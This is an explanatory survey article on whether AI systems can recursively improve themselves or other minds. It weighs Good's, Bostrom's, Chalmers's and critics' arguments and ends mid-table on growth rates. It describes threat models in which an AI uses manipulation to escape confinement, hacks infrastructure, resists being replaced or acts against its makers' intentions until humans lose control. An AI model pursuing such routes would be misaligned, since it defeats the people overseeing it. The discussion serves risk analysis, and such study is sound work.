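# Self-improvement and mind improvement: whether an AI system can raise its own capabilities or those of other minds

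## What counts as improving oneself or another mind

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a change a system makes to itself or its direct successor that raises its capabilities. Mind improvement means raising the capabilities of another mind, whether an AI system, a person or a group. Self-improvement becomes recursive when each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, and it remained theoretical for decades. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have turned parts of it into ordinary engineering because they can write software and run experiments on other models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 onwards, 74 percent of them from 2026.

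These two powers would differ from domain skill, meaning ability at one kind of task such as chess, persuasion or chemistry, because a system that had them could acquire the skills it lacked. They matter for catastrophic risk because a safety test measures what a system can do on the day of the test. If the system can later make itself or another system more capable, it could gain an ability nobody tested it for, such as breaking into computer networks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low catastrophic risk by automating research and development, and judged that the company had not adequately supported it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions, and that such faults could compound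 as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that these systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

### What there is to change

A present-day AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of routes from human-level to superhuman AI, outlines how developers set these weights. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts human-made text well. Several rounds of fine-tuning follow, some of which teach the model to follow instructions, while others reward it for successful attempts. These later rounds have recently begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the model does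 not learn from its conversations.

A scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the ordinary program around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and determines when it should stop. Chen and colleagues call a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers only once.

The scaffold is the easiest part to change, because it is text and code that the agent can read and edit. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing systems by the part they alter. One of these, GEPA, rewrites an agent's instructions based on records of its runs. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from successful and failed attempts and stores them for later use, and the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own program.

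Weights are harder to change directly, because nobody can yet identify which ones in a large network to alter for a given skill. Developers normally change them through more training instead. A system called SEAL writes its own training material, fine-tunes on it, and uses the updated model's score as a reward for learning to write better material.

A change to training data or training methods mostly benefits the next model. The gains from better methods can be very large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Economists of AI call such gains increases in algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given capability takes less compute.

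A model that spends more computation on a problem, by reasoning at length or comparing several attempts, often answers better, but the benefit doesn't carry over to later problems unless the system retains something from the work. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) excludes buying more memory or faster processors, because this doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. This definition is reasonable but awkward for assessing risk, since a system that rents ten times the computing power may be more dangerous whether or not that counts as self-improvement.

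### Three grades of self-improvement

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification need not make anything better. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to escape detection. Self-improvement, in his scheme, covers both a single change and a long series of changes, and it helps to consider these separately.

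His own example does this well. A program that rewrites other programs to run faster is given its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster, which is a single change to itself. A second pass might add 3 percent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The program has now improved itself repeatedly, but by a fixed method. It runs faster but still has only the optimizations it started with, so the gains stop once it has applied them all.

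Improvement is recursive only if the method of improving also gets better. *Dalek* (2026) summarises a small example, a 2024 experiment called STOP. In it, an "improver" program uses a language model, whose weights never change, to revise other programs, guided by a score. The improver is then given its own code to revise, so any gain makes it better at improving programs. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with weaker models.

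Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a notation that makes the difference exact. In simplified form:

*X*′ = *I*(*X*, Φ)

Here *X* is what is being improved, *X*′ is the improved version, Φ is the feedback on how well *X* did, and *I* is the improver, meaning everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A single improvement applies *I* once, and repeated improvement applies the same *I* many times. In recursive improvement, *I* itself also changes. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a series of ever better agents does not show that the ability to produce further improvements has grown, because a fixed *I* could have produced them all.

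The grade of self-improvement does not depend on which part of the system changes, so new weights do not rank above a new entry in memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, makes the same point about what counts as evidence. A robot may learn to grasp cups through changes to its weights without getting better at learning to grasp other objects.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes testing three things: whether the system acts better, whether its new training procedure teaches better, and whether the improver, once improved, can improve itself. A rising score is evidence only of the first. To test the last, experimenters would give every version an equal budget and failures it had never seen. They would then have the improver revise itself twice, once using the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with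 that knowledge frozen. The version that used the knowledge should outperform both the other version and the improver that produced it.

Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard, under which a truly recursive system escapes diminishing returns and its improvements grow over time. This combines getting better at making improvements with speeding up, and the first can happen without the second. A research team that doubles its efficiency every year, in a field where each discovery takes four times as much work as the last, has improved its method and will still slow down. In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) found that by September 2026 studies had shown systems becoming better at producing their own later updates in limited settings, but none had established reliable acceleration. *Self-Reference in Large Language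 Models* (2026), which adopts Yampolskiy's levels, places no deployed system convincingly at the top one.

Some newer scales measure autonomy instead. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scheme by researchers in China that begins with development led largely by people and rises as AI systems take over the work. Measuring autonomy is useful for oversight, but it doesn't measure improvement, since a machine can work alone indefinitely using a method that never gets better.

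### Where the self ends

A program may replace most of its own source code over many rounds of recursive improvement, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" could then refer to. He suggests thinking of the system as building a different system that pursues the same goals better. Others draw the boundary elsewhere, which causes much confusion in the debate.

In its narrowest sense, the "self" in self-improvement is one running program. Simon Lermen defends this meaning in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* and traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and in 2008 used it to mean an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is thinking with. Lermen argues that present models have no special insight into their own workings, and that an AI doing AI research may mostly select data, tune settings and build training exercises, much as human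 researchers do. Lermen expects this to give slower feedback than direct self-editing and to raise a different safety problem. A system that understood how it encoded its own preferences might be able to preserve them, whereas an automated researcher would have the same trouble aligning its successor that people have now.

Anthropic uses a wider boundary that includes a model and its successors. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. A still wider boundary includes the whole research operation, with its staff, AI agents, automated tests and computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process at that level. In its model, the self-improvement loop can be strong even with many people in it, provided they evaluate and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. Yampolskiy called such mixtures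 "indirect" recursive improvement, but he hesitated to call the human-and-AI version self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same.

The evidence needed to show self-improvement depends on what counts as the self. For one running program, comparing performance before and after the change, with the same model and compute, is nearly enough. That comparison gives little evidence that a company has improved itself, because the same change might save only a few engineers an afternoon of work.

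Evidence that a line of models improves itself has to show that earlier models helped improve later ones. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic acknowledges that the multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but the comparison between models is fair. It shows that later models are far better at one piece of AI research. It doesn't show how much of that progress came from earlier models and how much from their human developers.

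When the self is a whole company, a suitable measure of self-improvement would be the pace of progress, minus the progress that extra staff and chips would have brought anyway. The amount of work that AI does is a poor substitute for this measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which also treats the self as a research arrangement rather than a single program, notes that growing AI participation does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement.

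The verifier, meaning whatever judges that a change is good, is easy to leave outside the boundary of the system by accident. It may be a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. If people write the tests, those people are part of the "self" that is improving, even if they never touch the code. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive improvement, which also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly everything in their collection is of the bounded kind. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) also points to the role of verification in arguing against optimistic forecasts. Salvaggio argues that models have gained most where a computer can check the answer, and that it does not follow that they are gaining the other abilities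 they would need to do research on themselves.

### Other minds

Building a successor model is a borderline case. The successor has its own weights, but it takes over its builder's work, so by convention this counts as self-improvement. Improving an unrelated model is a clearer case of mind improvement. Zhou and colleagues call the improving system a "teacher" when it is separate from the agent it changes.

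In software, revising one answer is different from changing the system that will give the next one. The same distinction applies to people. A person who writes a better report with an AI's help may or may not write a better one a month later without it. Uplift is the extra that a person or team produces with AI compared with working without it. Only a gain that lasts without the AI is an improvement in the person's own mind, though an employer, or someone worried about misuse, may care just as much about uplift.

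A group can improve even if none of its members do. A research institute solves problems that no single scholar could, and *From AGI to ASI* applies the same idea to organisations made of AI agents, such as a fully automated corporation. Running more copies of a model doesn't make any copy more intelligent, but the organisation they form could be much more capable than any one of them. So a system could make a group more capable even if it were only good at dividing up work.

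Improving minds may not be a single ability. Choosing training data for a model, tutoring a teenager and reorganising a laboratory require different knowledge, so a system could be excellent at one and useless at the others.

### From feedback loop to explosion

Even when the self is clearly defined, writers use "recursive self-improvement" for outcomes that differ greatly in size. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, found the usage so inconsistent that they based their analysis on four narrower terms.

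A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes its input. Most technologies have one, and AI has had them for a long time. Research and development is automatable when AI can independently make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might still do the work because of regulation or slow adoption. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An intelligence explosion, in one strict sense, means that capability reaches infinity in finite time.

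Hypothetical numbers show the difference between the last two. Suppose staff and chips stay constant and capability, on some scale, doubles every twelve months forever. Growth is exponential, but its rate is steady, so progress isn't accelerating in this sense. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then 9, 8 and 7.5, levelling off near 7, progress accelerates but capability never becomes infinite. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. For example, if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), an endless series of doublings fits into two years. No physical machine could complete that series, so the strict definition of an intelligence explosion applies only to mathematical models. In looser use, the term means any very rapid, compounding rise in machine capability.

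Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, since new ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them. Acceleration could also, in principle, come before full automation, in a laboratory still full of people, because the definition holds human labour constant rather than removing it.

No single kind of evidence settles these questions. Philosophical argument can show what would follow if intelligence helped to create more intelligence, but not how fast it would happen. Proofs about self-rewriting programs hold for any program that meets their assumptions, but they don't establish which real programs do. Economic models reduce the dispute to a few measurable quantities, and any errors in the measurements carry over to the results. Experiments on AI systems can detect an improvement as it happens and test what caused it, though a gain on one benchmark over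 a few rounds may not continue or extend to other tasks. With people, a randomised trial can separate the effect of the AI from what they would have learned anyway, and can check whether it lasts once the AI is taken away. Measurements inside AI companies come closest to the process that most worries people, but as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only what the laboratories publish.

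## Why improving minds is said to differ from skill at a task

The argument that an ability to improve minds is unlike other abilities is about sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted it into a few lines, which separate into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
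2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good assumes step 2. He treats designing minds as one intellectual activity among others, like proving theorems or playing chess, so a machine that is better than us at all of them must be better at this one. The logic is sound, but his definition compares the machine with individual people, whereas thousands of people work together to build a modern AI system, using computers, textbooks and one another's code. A machine could therefore be better than every individual engineer and still be worse at building AI than the companies that employ them.

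There is a smaller gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that beats people at design can't necessarily design something better than itself. The gap closes if people built the machine and it is about the best they could build. Because it designs better than they do, it could then build something better than itself. The philosophers David Chalmers and David Thorstad disagree about how far and how fast such a process would run.

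Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described the process more concretely. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's intelligence only a few percent more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978. Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it. In that case, he thought selectively bred human geniuses could bring explosive progress and might even find a way past the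 ceiling. From the start, he treated improving machines and improving people as two ways to reach the same goal.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In the sixth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Good's sketch into a list of tasks that would matter to a system trying to gain power. He preferred this to measuring machines by IQ because, he writes, we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could actually do. He said that a system has a "superpower" if it excels enough at one of the tasks. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that the system's ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of civilization combined.

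| Superpower | Skills it includes | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on enhancing cognition, improving how groups arrive at beliefs | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion | Recruit human help, talk its way out of confinement |
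| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Take over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technology | Build weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Buy influence, services and hardware |

The skills in the top row cover every kind of mind that a system might improve. Programming improves AI systems, research on cognition could improve people, and better "social epistemology" (Bostrom's term) would improve groups.

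Bostrom singles out skill at amplifying intelligence because a system that has it can acquire the other skills. He imagines a "seed AI", an early system whose main strength is improving itself. It might be good at mathematics and programming but very bad at dealing with people. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that such a system could never manipulate anyone, because with enough skill at amplifying intelligence it could build whatever modules it lacked, including empathy and political judgment.

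This relies on a distinction from his third chapter. A mind's direct reach is what it can do itself. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after developing new technology, such as other minds. He compares three kinds of superintelligence: one that works like a human mind but much faster, one made of many smaller minds, and one that is qualitatively smarter. Their direct reaches differ. The fast mind does best on long chains of steps that must happen in order, and the collective does best on work that divides into separate parts. The qualitatively smarter mind might solve problems that neither of the others could. Their indirect reaches are equal, because each could eventually build the other two.

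By the same reasoning, Bostrom puts present-day humanity in that class, provided that we can eventually build any superintelligence. Indirect reach therefore doesn't account for how long it takes to gain a capability, which is a serious omission when the subject is risk. A mind-improving machine would differ from us in how soon it could gain the same capabilities, and Bostrom says that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could produce the others faster than we could.

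He also says that a system's starting abilities, above some minimum, matter a good deal if it has competitors but hardly matter if it has none. For example, if an AI system needs two years to become good at hacking, people have two years to notice and shut it down.

### Skills that yield results and a power that yields skills

The claim that mind improvement is distinct can now be put exactly. A domain skill takes a problem in some field and yields a result. The power to improve minds takes a field and yields a skill. For a field *D*:

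skill in *D*: problem in *D* → result

improver: *D* → skill in *D*

The value of an improver depends on how many fields it works in and on how much time, computation and practice each new skill takes. If one of those fields is building improvers, the system can improve itself, and improvement can become recursive.

If someone adds a new piece to chess, a program that beats every human player may be useless until its developers retrain it. A different kind of system could take the rules of any board game and train a program to play it. This system may be unable to play chess itself, but given the rules of Go, chess with the new piece, or a newly invented game, it would produce an expert player after some days of computation. Testing how well the system itself plays would reveal almost nothing about the players it could produce.

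A real program has come close to this for a single game. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, became far stronger than any human at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that the gain was very fast even though it involved nothing he would call a seed AI. The program improved through a fixed training method written by people.

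The example also shows how narrow the ability to improve other programs can be. A board game has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. The game trainer couldn't train programs for diplomacy or drug development, which have none of these. It also couldn't improve itself by designing a better game trainer, since that task is not a board game.

The distinction is less clear in people, because anyone who can study can improve a mind to some degree. A chess player who learns Chinese has slowly added a new skill to a mind. Software differs mainly in that a learned skill can be passed on directly. Bostrom points out that a program can be copied exactly and that copies might share what they learn by exchanging files, if they store it in compatible formats. A billion copies could each have by evening what one of them learned in the afternoon, while a human child has to learn what their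 parents know from the beginning. A system that creates skills is therefore more valuable if it creates them in software, where each skill has to be created only once.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that there is an amount of intelligence to raise. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, he objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value and even writes differential equations for it. Davis thinks that Bostrom's case for a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence is much weaker without this simplification. Processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis adds that speed only saves time, since a machine that runs a tenth as fast can do the same work in ten times as long. This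 is true, but a project that takes the fast machine four years would take the slow one forty, which is too long to matter in a contest.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replies that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims, and that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite. The complaint about treating intelligence as a single quantity is harder to dismiss. Bostrom writes the rate of change in a system's intelligence as design effort divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He calls the formula merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these things, but even a qualitative formula of this kind treats intelligence as a quantity that changes.

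The argument shifts between two senses of "intelligence". In Good's step 2 it is a collection of activities, including designing machines, but by step 4 it is an amount that grows. The activities in a collection may improve separately or not at all. If intelligence is instead an amount, such as a score on reasoning tests, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in an exchange on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, Pinker wrote, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any human, though that ability does not help to cure cancer.

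François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, denies that general intelligence exists. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He argues that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

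Yudkowsky's answer uses a simple rule for predicting coin flips, Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails from a coin that may be biased, it gives the chance that the next flip is heads as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a chance of one in six. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two in three. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is unbeatable for a coin with exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule is nearly as good after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person is more general still, because a person would notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, a pattern Laplace's rule can never detect.

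None of these predictors wins in every conceivable world. But the theorem gives worlds of pure noise the same weight as worlds with patterns, and our universe doesn't seem to be a random one, as a contributor to the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* observes. Yudkowsky is right that one system can be more general than another in the world we live in, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine more general than a person. But his ranking orders predictors without measuring how far apart they are, so it doesn't supply the quantity that Davis found missing.

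Improvement can also compound without any such quantity, if the system gets better at everything AI research requires. If it gets better at only one skill, the others soon limit its progress. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent writing code. A system that writes code ten times as fast finishes in 55 days, which is less than twice the original pace. If intelligence is many abilities, a system has to improve more of them before its gains compound.

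### Narrow builders and hired researchers

Building AI might itself be a narrow skill. Many brilliant people couldn't train a neural network, and a machine could likewise be excellent at law and medicine but poor at machine learning. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be skilled at building AI only because he defines it as the best at everything. Real systems have uneven abilities, so high general ability doesn't show that a system would be good at improving minds.

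However, a narrow skill may pose a greater risk than a broad one, because a system could start building better systems before it matched people at everything. Bostrom expects his seed AI to be uneven in this way. Claude Mythos Preview already has one such narrow skill, speeding up training code. Experiments on research agents test how much of AI research such skills cover.

Bostrom himself doubts that an AI could be superb at engineering and bad at everything else, since it would have to interpret what its users want, predict how a design would behave in practice and deal with unexpected faults. The same doubt applies to an AI that is good only at building minds. To train a good negotiator, a system must be able to tell good negotiation from bad or have access to someone who can. Without such judgment, its own or someone else's, a system could produce skills only in fields where results are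 easy to score.

Another objection is that this power exists but is not special, because a system could achieve the same thing with money or persuasion. A system that made a fortune on the stock market could hire AI researchers to improve it, and a very persuasive one might get them to do it for free. Bostrom concedes much of this, writing that a system with the strategizing superpower might get human programmers to choose it as their project, and that several combinations of powers would lead to the full set.

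In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagines a trading AI that acquires a large share of the world's wealth, and says any intelligence explosion would then come from hiring labour and not from the AI's own work. Another replies that the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader dominate them. Hiring researchers differs from the AI doing the work itself because researchers can ask questions, leave or go to the police, and a fortune that size would attract attention. People can also build only what people know how to build, so if a machine ever became a better designer than any human team, humans could not match its work at any salary.

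The objection shows that mind improvement isn't the only way to acquire missing skills, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are just as good. The rich trader still has to pay somebody to do the improving. Weak results on tests of AI research therefore aren't enough to rule out later gains, since a system that is good at earning money or winning people over might get others to do that research.

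### Brains and culture

Bostrom opens his chapter on superpowers by arguing from human history that much more intelligent minds would also be much more powerful. Human brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. This lets us pass on culture more effectively, so knowledge accumulates, which eventually led to spacecraft and hydrogen bombs. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) calls human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.

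Davis replies that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared, and it brought no such power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether the right comparison might instead be an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant's brain is enormously larger than a mouse's, yet elephants don't run the world. The evolution of brains shows that extra intelligence can bring little extra power for a very long time and then a great deal. It doesn't show which of these would happen with intelligence beyond ours.

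The guide in *Superintelligence 8* identifies a different weakness. If humans became powerful by transmitting culture, the crucial change may have been a better ability to store and communicate information, and general intelligence may have had little to do with it. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with tools. For example, a surgeon today may be no more intelligent than a Stone Age hunter, but can replace a heart valve.

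Chollet bases his whole case on this difference. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he complains that the explosion argument treats intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, like the height of a building. In the essay, he argues that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, computers and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned a single language of a few thousand words and never seen writing. People with extraordinary IQs today don't take over the world or solve its great open problems. He then turns to the assumption in Good's step 2, arguing that civilization as a whole, rather than any individual, will build superhuman AI over a long time. He concludes that this AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself.

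Yudkowsky disputes the use of human geniuses as evidence. He argues that all humans have nearly the same brain, in slightly different sizes, so the differences between us can't show how far minds in general may differ. The smartest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no ape could. He also gives two cases in which a single mind beat an accumulated culture. AlphaGo Zero overtook the whole human tradition of Go in three days. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players.

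These cases prove less than Yudkowsky wants them to. Kasparov had absorbed centuries of chess theory, so his win shows that one very good mind with a culture can beat many ordinary minds with the same culture, not what a mind can do without one. AlphaGo Zero did start with nothing, but it could learn Go entirely by playing, whereas nobody can discover a drug's side effects just by thinking about it. But Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. If it takes a civilization to build the first superhuman AI, that AI wouldn't necessarily need an equal civilization, and as much time, to build the next one, because it would start with the finished work in front of it.

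Today's language models also start with much of human culture because they learn from what people have written, so Chollet's child of 10,000 years ago is a poor comparison for them. But a system that only reads still cannot learn the parts of culture that nobody wrote down or the results of experiments that nobody has run.

If culture does matter more than individual brains, the most valuable way to improve minds may be to help groups of researchers, or copies of an AI system, share findings and catch errors. Bostrom includes this in intelligence amplification, although he says little about it. In 1962, Good wrote that machines able to communicate directly could act as a single machine, while human committees depend on slow speech. Chollet's objection therefore weakens the case for one brain redesigning itself in isolation much more than the case for mind improvement in general.

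### With and without a general factor

Psychologists speak of a general factor of intelligence because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The strongest version of the claim about mind improvement requires machines to have a similar factor, a single underlying ability that would make a system better at everything if it were raised. A system that improved by practising mathematics would then also become more persuasive. Davis's and Pinker's objections are serious for this version. Good and Bostrom give no evidence that machines have such a factor, and the correlation between human abilities is weak evidence about software, which people can train on one task alone.

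A more modest version of the claim does not require a general factor. In this version, a system produces skills in many different fields, one at a time, using a manageable amount of resources for each. The game trainer does this for board games, and needs only a method that carries over from one game to the next and a way to score each attempt. For improvement to be recursive, the system must also be able to produce skill at building AI, which does not require a general factor either.

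If machines have a general factor, developers who make a system better at something harmless could unintentionally make it better at something dangerous too. They would have to test for dangerous abilities after every substantial improvement, whatever its purpose. If skills come one at a time, a person or an AI system would have to develop the dangerous one deliberately, which takes training data, computation and a way to score success. These leave traces that an overseer with access to the computers could look for.

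## Arguments that the gains would be fast or slow

An overseer would have less time to notice such traces if improvements followed one another quickly. People who expect fast gains usually start by arguing that engineers can do things to a program that nobody can do to a brain.

### The advantages of being software

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys these advantages for AI systems and for uploads, meaning hypothetical human minds moved into a computer. The largest is probably copying. Raising an American child to 18 costs between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars on average, and people usually need two or three decades before they can do productive work. Another copy of a trained program needs only hardware to run on. Copying would therefore speed up the growth of a research workforce, though it does less for work that has to happen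 in order. If *n* copies can share a fraction *f* of a job, Amdahl's law gives the speedup as

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *n*)

If a thousand copies of an AI system can share nine-tenths of a job, they finish it only about ten times as fast as one copy would. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people partly avoid this limit because they tend to take on larger problems when they have more processors, and mostly the shareable part of the work grows.

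Running a program faster shortens the time a project spends on thinking. Even a 10 percent speed advantage gives the faster mind more than an extra month of thinking every year. But running it faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory or grow a cell culture.

A mind that can be paused and saved could work through the hours that people lose to tiredness. Sotala describes an upload that works until it tires and is then replaced by a copy of itself saved when it was rested. Language models already work somewhat like this, since each new conversation can start from the same fixed weights.

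An AI system that can edit itself could make very large single improvements. On one benchmark problem in production planning, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. For present models, this advantage applies mainly to the scaffold and the training code, which people can read, unlike the weights.

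A system could also try out changes on thousands of copies, keep the versions that improve and delete the rest. This would speed up the search for good changes, because a bad one would waste some computation but leave the original system unharmed. However, some faults take a long time to appear, so Sotala expects the copies to need intensive testing over an extended period.

All this makes it likely that machine researchers could do more in a year than the same number of people. Whether they would keep speeding up depends on how much each discovery helps with the next.

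### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument in a form that makes this dependence explicit. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

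The second premise requires an "extendible" method of making AI, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software isn't either, because beyond some point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably is extendible, and today's leading systems are built with it.

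The third premise rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI to surpass its makers is δ times as intelligent as they are. Its successor can then be at least δ times as intelligent again, and after *n* generations

*G*(*n*) ≥ δⁿ × *G*(0)

where *G* is intelligence and *G*(0) is our own. With a gain of 10 percent each time, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level at generation 49. Chalmers also considers what happens if the thesis fails, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The whole endless series then comes to about 21 percent, which nobody would call an explosion.

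The formula is expressed in generations rather than years. Chalmers bases his claim about speed on a separate assumption, that these systems would run on hardware much faster than our brains. By "soon" he means only "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

His evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one case from the earliest years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns won't diminish over many generations. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did,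 so intelligence and design ability are different things. Thorstad is right about the example. Supporting the thesis would require measuring several generations of AI systems, each of which had helped to build the next.

Chalmers answers critics who deny that intelligence is one quantity. His argument needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and another ability we care about that rises with it. The link between them can be indirect. For example, better programmers might build better negotiators without negotiating well themselves.

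Chalmers also lists ways in which the explosion could fail to happen. Humans might be near the ceiling of possible intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish, which he considers the most serious of these structural obstacles. A system might keep improving one ability without improving many others. Or people or AI systems might be able to build smarter successors but not do so, because of a war, an energy shortage, or a decision not to. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely obstacle. When he discussed government prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the United States would not stop the work, because another country might then succeed first.

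### The same effort, with different results

Bostrom's ratio brings time into the argument:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of further improvement

Effort here means design work, weighted by its quality. Difficulty is the amount of effort needed to add one point of capability. In this example, a system starts with 100 points of capability and 100 units of effort a month, and each further point initially takes 10 units. The table shows how many months capability takes to reach two, four and eight times its starting level.

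| Cost of one more point | People supply constant effort | The system supplies effort in proportion to its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles when capability doubles | 15, 75, 315 | 10, 30, 70 |
| Stays the same | 10, 30, 70 | 7, 14, 21 |
| Halves when capability doubles | 7, 14, 21 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 |

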